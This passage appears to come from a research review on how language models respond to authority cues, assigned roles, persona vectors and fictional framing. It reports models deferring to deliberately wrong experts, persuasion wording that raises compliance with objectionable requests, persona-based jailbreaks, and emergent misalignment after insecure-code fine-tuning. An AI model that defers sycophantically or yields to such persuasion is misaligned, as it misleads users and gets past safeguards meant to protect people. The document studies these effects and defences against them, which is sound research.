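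*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on medicine, law and algebra, adding a one-line endorsement of an answer and varying the endorser's rank in four steps. A version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 54% on a set of medical exam questions without an endorsement. Its score fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 when a board-certified physician did. It rose by 38 points when the physician endorsed the correct answer.

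Qwen2.5-14B was an exception. On the algebra problems, its accuracy rose by 11 points when a professor endorsed a wrong answer and by 19 points when a high-school student did. Apparently the extra line helped this model for some reason unrelated to who was speaking, and the professor's rank reduced the gain. An experiment that compared only the professor's endorsement with a bare question would have missed the effect of rank.

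How much of the effect comes from the source, then, and how much from naming an answer at all? For *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues attributed the same hint to a professor, a friend or a dog. They ran three small reasoning models hundreds of times on each question, with reasoning switched on, and found that a simple rule described most of the change:

new log odds = old log odds + α(source) + η(question, option)

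The log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). α depends only on who gives the hint, and η depends on how easily a hint can shift the probability of a given answer to a given question. The professor had the largest effect, while the friend and the dog had nearly identical, clearly positive effects. The dog's hints tended to work on the same questions as the friend's, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. So a good part of what looks like deference to a person is a response to seeing an answer singled out.

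The rule also helps compare experiments. A shift of 1 in the log odds takes an option from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. The same cue therefore seems stronger on questions where the model was undecided than on those where it was sure. This may partly explain why credentials had so little effect in Barkett's pilot, where the model was given the whole film review, and so much on hard exam questions.

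### Requests that models should refuse

Authority can also affect whether a model complies at all. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). They compared prompts that used one of seven classic principles of persuasion with control prompts of similar length, tone and context. Authority wording raised compliance from 25% to 35%. Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was significant in 19.

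Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven principles, although the underlying requests were the same. This 38-point spread is nearly four times the effect of authority, and it came from the surrounding wording that each control shared with its persuasive counterpart. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to rank the principles. If they had compared the authority prompts with the controls for another principle, they could have found almost any effect, including a negative one.

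Their pilot a year earlier, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found much larger effects in 28,000 conversations with one older model, GPT-4o mini. Authority raised compliance from 32% to 72%, and the seven principles together raised it from 33.3% to 72.0%. The models, the requests and the wording all changed between the two studies, so the drop in authority's effect from 40 points to 10 doesn't by itself show that models have become better at resisting it. The newer models also had reasoning enabled throughout, and without a condition in which it was off, the experiment can't show how much reasoning helped.

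Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn to defer to credentialed experts from human text, where people often do so, and that human raters then reinforce the pattern by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. This is close to the statistical explanation but adds a role for post-training. It remains a hypothesis because neither study examined a base model or changed any training data, so their results can't rule out that the raters' preferences alone caused the deference.

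### Does looking credible help?

An influential early study found that relevance affected which evidence convinced models far more than the stylistic marks of credibility that people look for. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web paragraphs that disagreed on a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which side each model took. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made a paragraph slightly less convincing. Adding a line to say that the text was about the question made it considerably more convincing.

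The models in that study, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, but the set-up probably matters more than their age. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, and told the models to use only the information in the text. They tested whether a paragraph *reads* as credible, which is different from telling a model who wrote it. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, add that the study's questions were not neutrally worded, and that models tend to agree with what a question implies. Using neutral questions on 107 disputed issues, they found that nine leading models readily changed position when given arguments for one side. They describe their sources as authoritative but did not compare them with less authoritative ones, so their results show the effect of arguments, not authority.

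Later work that names the source gets a different result. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or event, so no model could already know the answer. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Overall, government bodies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports experiments with a range of models and uses in which a source's identity sometimes completely overrode the content. Simple instructions often failed to prevent this.

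Yet academic titles had only a weak effect in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, which fits Barkett's pilot better than the results for the physician and the professor. The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues always had a titled person contradict an untitled one, with each offering a table of facts. In the exam experiments, a single expert endorsed a single answer and nobody disagreed.

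Evidence can limit the effect of authority too. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) challenged four models on 12 health claims. They varied the source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The models hardly changed their positions on clearly false claims, whatever the source. They changed their positions on exaggerated or overly absolute claims, and when the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone shifted them further.

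### When deferring is right

That last pattern looks sensible. Someone who can't assess the evidence directly has good reason to consider who is presenting it, and a model that ignored a physician on a medical question it was unsure of would do worse. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that giving models information about the credibility of media sources improved their verdicts when documents conflicted. Most experiments on deference, by contrast, use an expert whom the researchers have deliberately made wrong, and the model has no way of knowing this.

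By Ravikiran and Vohra's figures, the models got 49.9% of the questions right with a filler sentence, 84.9% with a correct expert and 30.0% with a wrong one. As a rough calculation, if experts are right a fraction q of the time, deferring as these models did gives an accuracy of 84.9q + 30.0(1 − q), which exceeds 49.9 once q is above about 0.36. Real subject experts would presumably be right much more often than that, although their mistakes may be more tempting than options picked at random. On these questions, then, the 41.1% of answers that switched could be a side effect of a policy that is right on the whole.

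*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the more competent a model is, the more reliable a source must be before its advice helps. A source of fixed reliability could therefore help a model on hard questions and harm the same model on easy ones. Deciding whether to defer based on the source alone was not optimal for any of the nine models tested.

To say when a model has deferred too much, we need a standard for how far it should have moved. *BASIL* (2025) and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) both use Bayes' rule for this, and the latter describes factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's view by more than its value as evidence justifies. For a question with four options, Guo and colleagues could work out the right amount. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names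 the correct option with probability r and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − r)/3, so hearing it name an option should shift that option's log odds by

log( 3r / (1 − r) )

A source that is right 90% of the time should shift the log-odds of its answer by 3.3, and one that is right half the time by 1.1. At 25%, which is chance with four options, the shift should be zero, and below that it should be negative, because the source's answer is then less likely to be right than a random guess. But when Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma models that a source was right 25% of the time, or even 0%, the models still moved substantially towards its answer. The models did move away from an option when the prompt explicitly stated that it was not the answer, so they could use negative information in that form. A small shift towards the source's answer also remained when the prompt described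 the source as malicious.

Respect for expertise can't justify that result. But models differ in how much a source's stated accuracy affects them. When Ravikiran and Vohra described the source of the wrong answer as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, Gemma 4 31B switched answers on 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of the questions it had previously got right, so it at least deferred more to sources described as more accurate. Qwen3-32B switched on 27.3%, 28.2% and 25.9%, so the stated accuracy made little difference. GPT-5.4 stayed between 7% and 10%, which might reflect either confidence in its own answers or indifference to the source's record.

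A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or it can judge correctly and then fail to use the judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating these two failures. Guo and colleagues stated the reliability in the prompt, which leaves little room for misjudgement, but a model can still fail to use the information. Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap between judgement and use when they asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one it had shown when settling a disagreement.

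Outside the laboratory, a model seldom gets a source's accuracy rate and usually has only someone's word that the source is reliable. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that anyone can vouch for a source without giving anything up, so a listener learns little from the endorsement if the speaker may have other interests. A user who types "I'm a doctor" therefore offers only weak evidence, and a note with its own source labeled "verified" is hardly better. How far such a claim should shift a model's response depends on how often the people who make it are telling the truth, which may not be often when they are asking for something the model should refuse.

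Repetition can be used to test how models weigh sources without estimating how honest each source is. If a source says the same thing twice, the second statement adds no evidence, so a reader who preferred a rival source should still prefer it. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference. With further training, they reduced this bias by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

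## What changes when a model is assigned a role?

A system prompt that begins "You are a doctor" gives the model evidence about whoever is writing the answer, whereas a user who writes "I'm a doctor" gives it evidence about the user. If the latent-variable account is right, the model given the role should continue the way documents by or about doctors usually continue. Besides medical content, those documents share a typical tone and vocabulary, opinions that doctors often hold and mistakes that doctors often make. Documents about doctors also record what other people think of them, so a role should bring in stereotypes too.

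Assigning a role should not give a model knowledge it lacks. A role only changes how much weight the model gives to each kind of writer it can imitate, so its average score can't exceed its score when imitating the best kind. Suppose a model gets 80% of an exam right when it imitates careful writers and 40% when it imitates careless ones (the figures are invented). If post-training has already put 95% of the weight on careful writers, the model scores 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 78% without a role. An expert role can add at most 2 points, while a role that moved all the weight to careless writers would lower the score by 38 points.

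So expert roles should barely improve a chat model's accuracy, while ignorant roles should lower it a lot. The Professor Smith prompt in Andreas's example had more room to help because those models, by default, answered much as people on the internet do. A role can still improve a chat model's accuracy if it leads the model to write out its working, as a maths teacher might, since the model can then get answers right that it would miss if it answered at once.

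### Early experiments

Some of the first systematic evidence came from *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023). In one experiment, models impersonated people of different ages in a game of repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs. Their willingness to explore changed with the assigned age, much as it does in human development. Models also answered better as an expert in the relevant field than as an expert in another field. In tasks that combined images and text, the roles brought out social biases about age, gender and race.

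The result for experts does not establish that a title improves a model's answers. As Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*, the study lacked a comparison without a persona. The wrong experts may have done worse than usual while the right ones did no better. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) included that comparison in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* and found that adding a persona to the system prompt did not improve performance across four model families and 2,410 factual questions.

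Roles can make answers worse, though. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 datasets and found that models reasoned less well as members of certain social groups. Sometimes a model declined to answer in the persona, which is easy to notice, but scores also fell with no outward sign of bias. Simple instructions did not remove the bias. This fits better with the idea that a role draws on text *about* people, including prejudiced text, than with faithful imitation, since belonging to a social group doesn't make someone bad at these reasoning problems.

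Any rewording of a prompt changes a model's answers somewhat, so some of these effects might have nothing to do with the role. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) estimated the effect of rewording by using 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Answers varied more across 162 personas than across the paraphrases for all seven models and all five datasets, which included questions about beliefs and values.

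### Do expert roles make answers more accurate?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues defined how a role should affect accuracy before they measured its effects. An expert role should never lower accuracy, an irrelevant detail such as a name should not change it, and a relevant attribute such as education should change it in the expected direction. They tested nine open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 27 tasks with clear right answers.

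Expert roles raised accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did particularly well, improving on 37% of tasks when the role named a fairly specific expertise chosen to suit each question. With Gemma 2 27B, very narrow expert roles lowered accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

Irrelevant details were more of a problem. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the effect because it comes from the worst of twelve names or six colours, and a harmless name will sometimes score badly by chance. But accuracy also fell significantly in a regression that pooled the results. The statistical explanation doesn't obviously predict that a favourite colour would make a model less accurate. Explaining the drop by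 saying that people who announce their favourite colour are often children would be choosing the documents to fit the result.

Assigning an uneducated role, on the other hand, lowered accuracy surprisingly little. On a scale from "uneducated" to graduate level, each of the five steps up raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points in total. On many tasks, expert roles from unrelated fields did about as well as those from the right field. Accuracy should have fallen much further if the model had answered mostly as uneducated writers would, so a chat model in that role apparently still answers mostly as the competent Assistant would.

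Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer drop in accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where another model marks open-ended answers out of ten, expert roles raised the scores for extracting information (by 0.65), science (0.60) and reasoning (0.40), but lowered them for coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and maths (0.10). The role of a safety monitor raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%.

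Hu and colleagues suggest that a role engages an instruction-following mode and weakens factual recall. In their view, roles harm tasks that depend on pretraining and help tasks that depend on post-training. The division isn't very clean, since reasoning improved while maths got worse. They also did not look inside the models for such a mode. Part of the pattern may come from how the answers were marked. As they note, the science role added no facts but made answers more structured, which the marking model rated more highly, and format earns no credit on a multiple-choice exam.

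Every role improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of two models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. An expert role that matched the task did no better than a random one. The extra context seems to have mattered more than the expertise.

Assigning a role changes a model's style more reliably than its accuracy, because a role only affects the output where different kinds of document would disagree. This is also why some cues had no effect in the knuckle example. A pirate and a physician would write nearly every sentence differently, but both would give the same capital of France. Style also reinforces itself, because each sentence in a pirate's voice is further evidence that a pirate is writing. Post-training probably adds to the difference, since it can reward a model for adopting whatever tone the prompt requests, but asking for expertise can't supply a fact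 that the weights don't contain.

The models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may be less easily distracted. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, however, larger models were no more robust to irrelevant details than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to ignore such details helped models with 70 billion parameters or more but made smaller ones worse.

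### What does it mean to play a character?

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain what calling this behavior role-play should and shouldn't imply. They start with a base model whose prompt makes it continue a dialogue as a certain character. The character can appear to have beliefs and intentions. Describing them helps predict its next reply, but doesn't imply that the network itself has beliefs.

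In one of their examples, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup names France as the reigning champions. A helpful and knowledgeable person would know better or admit to being out of date, but the answer is what we would expect from a simulation of such a person in 2018.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model does not settle on a part beforehand, as an actor normally does. They compare it with a game of 20 questions in which the model agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions and finally names, say, a teapot. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers. It had never chosen an object, and each answer only narrowed the range of objects that would fit. They likewise describe characters as a *superposition*, meaning a distribution over every character consistent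 with the text so far. This is essentially p(z | context). It also explains how a conversation can lead a model away from its assigned role without anyone telling it to change. They acknowledge that a private note naming the object would fix the choice. Current reasoning models can write such notes before they answer.

The phrase "plays a character" doesn't settle what, if anything, is behind the character. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network contains anything that represents its characters. They say that there is no authentic speaker behind the parts and that it is "role-play all the way down", but conversations alone can't establish that. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing pictures. In one, the network has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. In the other, it is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant as a simulation. They are unsure how completely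 the Assistant's traits explain what a model does. When a system can send email or spend money, it may matter little to the people affected whether it is really acting or only playing at it.

A model can also adopt a character more or less deeply. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reserve "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that recurs across contexts, such as the Assistant. A role may be only a shallow performance by such a persona. They cite an experiment in which the Assistant refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona did not refuse them. The same distinction would explain why playing an uneducated person reduced accuracy so little.

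### How do researchers find a trait inside a network?

If personas are more than a way of talking, something inside the network should correspond to them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for finding such things in 2025 and called the results *persona vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

1. Write paired instructions, one that elicits a trait such as sycophancy and one that suppresses it. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Their version uses 20 questions and five phrasings, or 100 answers for each side.
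2. Have a second model score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard the failures.
3. At one layer of the network, record the activations for each token of the remaining answers. These are the thousands of numbers that the network computes for the token at that point. Average them for each side.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

The last step gives

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average for answers that show the trait and h̄⁻ the average for answers that show its opposite. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions, should roughly cancel. To test the direction, researchers add a multiple of it while the model writes, replacing h with h + αv. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. They can also leave the network alone and measure how far its activations lie along v.

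According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found that system prompts, examples in the context and training data all move activations along these directions. A prompt does this for one conversation, whereas training changes the weights and so affects every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a common form of fine-tuning can learn to add a constant vector b to the activations at every token. If b equals αv, the result is identical to steering.

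This helps explain *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training has broad effects. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Chen's team and others found that such training shifts a model along directions for traits like "evil", and that subtracting those directions suppresses the behaviour. On a statistical reading, someone who slips flaws into code unasked is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training examples are evidence about what kind of person is writing.

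Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that such directions form long before any post-training. To suit base models, they replaced the instructions with a third-person description of a character called Alex and had the model continue the text. In OLMo 3 7B, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. The vector for evil reached nearly full strength early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. A vector from stories about an evil Alex raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points out of 100, compared with 18.8 for a vector from dialogues. The direction therefore seems to depend more on the character than on the format of the text.

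### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector captures one trait, but in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with five system prompts per role. A second model picked out the answers that fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get the role's vector. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as its ordinary self.

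They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The leading direction ordered the roles in almost the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants, 3% of the way in from that end of the range. On the other leading directions, it was much nearer the middle.

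The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference:

a = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully adopted roles)

It points in much the same direction as the leading component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean identical directions). *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) used a different method and found a compatible result: the default assistant lay near honest personas and away from deceptive ones.

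Steering along the axis changed how deeply models took on a role. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked about its origins, it normally named the company that developed it. When Lu and colleagues pushed its activations moderately away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks. In those cases, the model usually gave harmless advice rather than refusing outright.

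The axis appears to exist before a model is trained to act as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. When the text began "My job is to", steering made the models more likely to continue with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to mention a religious purpose. They also found nearly identical principal components in Gemma's base and chat versions. This is weaker evidence, because both versions processed answers that the chat version had generated, and the similarity may reflect the style of that text.

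A chat model's position on the axis can shift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that disclosed distress, demanded that the model describe its inner experience or asked for a particular author's voice tended to produce the least Assistant-like replies. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near the Assistant end.

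The latest user message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Much of the drift could therefore come from messages that become more intense as the conversation goes on, rather than from small effects adding up.

Earlier turns do have some effect of their own. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine". They left the text unchanged and altered only the activations stored from the model's own earlier turns, by about 15% along the axis. When they asked the model who it was, it gave the ghost answer all ten times without this change and called itself a language model all ten times with it.

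To keep a model near the Assistant end, Lu and colleagues set a floor on its position:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the floor. If the position is 3 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position back to 5. If the position is already above the floor, the formula changes nothing. Applying the formula at several neighbouring layers cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

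### What do these directions miss?

The axis measures how far a model is from its default, but it is a poor measure of what the model has become. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. Across all 275 roles, the correlation between position on the axis and later harmful answers was only moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. Together, the persona directions explained just 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the response. They also expect that some of the Assistant's character is in the weights and never appears as a direction in the activations.

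The same axis can represent different things at different points in a conversation. When Beckmann and Butlin held the model near the Assistant end of the axis only while it was writing, the readings during the user's messages hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the network uses the axis to represent the user during those messages.

A persona can also involve more than one direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the misaligned persona occupies a structured subspace. The directions that different models and training sets produce share a component but are far from identical. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether training on insecure code shifts every persona by the same amount, which would preserve the differences between personas. In a Qwen3 model, those differences ran along fewer directions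 after the training, so the training had changed how the personas were arranged in a way that a position on one axis can't describe.

Steering barely changes some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The nine traits connected with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong and barely increased, partly because a trait that scores 95 out of 100 can gain only 5 points. For "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that the method needs, but a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model did work. Failing to extract a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks one.

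Traits can also interfere with each other. Lambert describes research that combines personality vectors by simple algebra. When Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding two traits' vectors sometimes weakened both traits.

A vector that steers a model well may not be the one the network normally uses. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of more than 70 degrees), yet they still changed the chat model's behaviour. If directions that far apart can produce the same trait, successful steering shows that a direction can influence the trait, but not exactly how a prompt does so.

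## What changes when a request is set in a story or a hypothetical?

A story often gives the model a character to speak for, but it also changes what a sentence commits its writer to. A novelist who writes that the Moon is made of cheese isn't making a claim about the real Moon. Someone who quotes the claim asserts only that somebody made it, and someone who begins "if the Moon were made of cheese" is considering what would follow if it were true. Writers rely on readers to know these conventions, so human text continues differently after each one. A model that learns to predict that text should learn the differences.

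The continuations in this table are invented, but they show what each convention makes likely.

| Form | Text so far | A likely next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | The Moon is made of cheese. | No, it is mostly rock. |
| Reported speech | My grandfather says the Moon is made of cheese. | He also says he has been there. |
| Hypothetical | Suppose the Moon were made of cheese. | It would have about a third of its present mass. |
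| Fiction | The mouse climbed out of the rocket onto a Moon made of cheese. | She had brought crackers. |

A correction is likely to follow the direct statement, because a sincere claim like that rarely goes unchallenged. A correction could also follow the reported version, but the text may just as well go on about the grandfather. Correcting the hypothetical would miss its point, since "suppose" already implies that the Moon is not cheese. In the story, a correction would spoil the scene.

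The forms also differ in how much of the real world they keep. The hypothetical changes one fact and keeps real physics, so the density of cheese still determines the Moon's mass. The story changes more, since mice fly rockets, but crackers still go with cheese even though the story doesn't state this. A model has to infer from the wording which facts the writer has suspended. Therefore, z in the latent-variable account's formula has to cover the kind of claim a text makes as well as who wrote it.

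Logicians have a notation for this. In *Qiana*, a formal system from 2026 for reasoning about contexts, ist(c, p) means that p is true in context c. One of its examples compares the original *Romeo and Juliet* with a fan's version in which Romeo checks Juliet's pulse. The same rules hold in both. Juliet appears dead, a Romeo who checks her pulse believes she is alive, and a Romeo who believes she is dead dies. The single changed fact is enough to derive a tragic ending for one story and a happy one for the other. Contexts can also sit inside each other:

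ist(original, ist(believes(Romeo), ¬alive(Juliet)))

In the original play, Romeo believes that Juliet is not alive. The question "Is Juliet alive?" therefore has one answer according to Romeo and another according to the play, and outside the play Juliet doesn't exist. Ordinary text doesn't label these contexts, and users rarely specify which one they are asking about. The GPT-3 model in Andreas's example distinguished what Pat believed from what was true in the story when it had the narrator correct Pat's prediction.

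### Working inside the frame

Users often want a model to follow these conventions. A model that ignored fictional frames could not write a villain's lines or explain why Romeo drinks the poison, and one that ignored hypotheticals could not help with a physics problem about a frictionless surface. This flexibility also has a drawback, because refusals learned on direct requests carry over unevenly to other framings, as the jailbreak research reviewed by Geng and colleagues shows.

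Reasoning from invented premises is itself hard for models. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports results on CL-bench, a benchmark of 1,899 tasks, each based on a context supplied with the question. The researchers classed 56% of the tasks as based on fictional contexts, and their starting model got 17.5% of these right. After they trained it on altered versions of public documents, its score rose to 31.1%, then to 32.9% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. On tasks based on public documents, its score rose only from 9.0% to 14.1%.

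The gain on fictional contexts is striking because the training material came from real documents. Training on altered documents penalizes a model for answering from memory, since what it remembers is now wrong, and in an invented world it has nothing relevant to remember. A habit of taking premises from the text would help with both. Even after the training, the model failed two thirds of the fictional tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the public-document tasks may have been harder, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show that fiction is easier for models.

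### Does truth in a story stay apart from truth in the world?

There is less evidence on this question than on authority or roles. Most of the relevant experiments study role-play or implanted false claims and include fiction only as a side comparison. Geng and colleagues measured the effect of short fictional prefixes on obedience, not on truth.

The most direct comparison is by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They took yes-or-no questions with known answers, attached both "Yes" and "No" to each, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it processed the answer. They then fitted a classifier to tell true answers from false ones, and measured how well it separated them over a set of questions:

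margin = Σ [ φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer) ]

Here φ is the classifier's score for an answer. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation swaps the two scores, the question subtracts 3. A negative total margin means the network now represents the false answers the way it used to represent the true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues' first classifier had apparently learned to detect the answer that the situation called for, which in an ordinary conversation is the true one. When they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers, the margin became negative even for basic science. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training, so that it had to find the true answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

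With the improved classifier, they replayed two conversations as if Gemma had produced them, though it had not. In one, the model's side is about its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Questions about | No earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
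|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The margin likewise held roughly steady for general facts and turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The correct answers to the consciousness questions are debatable. The researchers used the answers they took to be factual, and they added the chakras conversation partly to have a less ambiguous case.

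Lampinen and colleagues then tried stories. The user asked for a science fiction story, the model's turn contained one, and the questions followed. The representations hardly changed after a story about a civilisation living inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test, but still much less than in the earlier conversations. The researchers conclude that models adapt more when the text implies that they have played a role than when the pretence is explicit.

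This fits the conventions of fiction. The claims in a story belong to its narrator or characters, so they are poor evidence about how the Assistant will answer the next question. In the replayed conversations, the Assistant had made the claims in its own voice, and speakers usually stand by what they have just said. A scripted argument between two copies of a model is also consistent with this. One copy argued that they were conscious and the other that they weren't, and the representations changed back and forth with the speaker.

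But the conversations also built up their claims over several turns while the stories came in a single reply, and the topics and test questions differed too. With only two stories, we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the fictional label. A stricter experiment would present the same claims in the same words, once as a story and once as the model's own opinion. Lampinen and colleagues also read the activations after the answer was in the text, so the results don't show that these representations caused the model's answers.

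Leaving a frame may be harder than entering it. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero, and unexpectedly lowered the margin for general facts.

### Saying something in character

Other experiments find that role-play changes the model's underlying representation of facts less than this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They tested it on claims that were accepted at the time but are now known to be false, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They used a classifier of true and false statements, scaled so that the average false statement scores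 0 and the average true one scores 1.

Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the truth scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05, to 0.43. When a user challenged such a claim, the model defended it 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for claims that were accepted in the character's time and are still true. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character, for example by giving up the aether while still speaking as Darwin. A system prompt alone made the model adopt the character's identity every time, but it also left the model's representation of truth nearly unchanged. Only a more intensive method, which trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself, had a larger effect. The model then defended 62% of the outdated claims, and their truth scores rose by 0.124.

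The representations may have flipped in Lampinen and colleagues' study but barely moved in Sturgeon and colleagues' because the models were given different kinds of evidence. Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations in which the model had already asserted the claims they then tested, or closely related ones. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly told the model who it was and left it to infer what that person would have believed. A stated claim is stronger evidence of a speaker's next answer than a biography is. However, the studies also used different models, topics and classifiers, and both classifiers may be tracking how well a statement fits the text so far. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their classifier.

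Explicit pretence also seems to be shallow. For *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) told a model to pretend that a false description of the world was true. It answered direct questions as if the description were true, but did so much less when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. That is the right behaviour for a hypothetical, since a person who supposes that the Moon is cheese can stop supposing it at any time.

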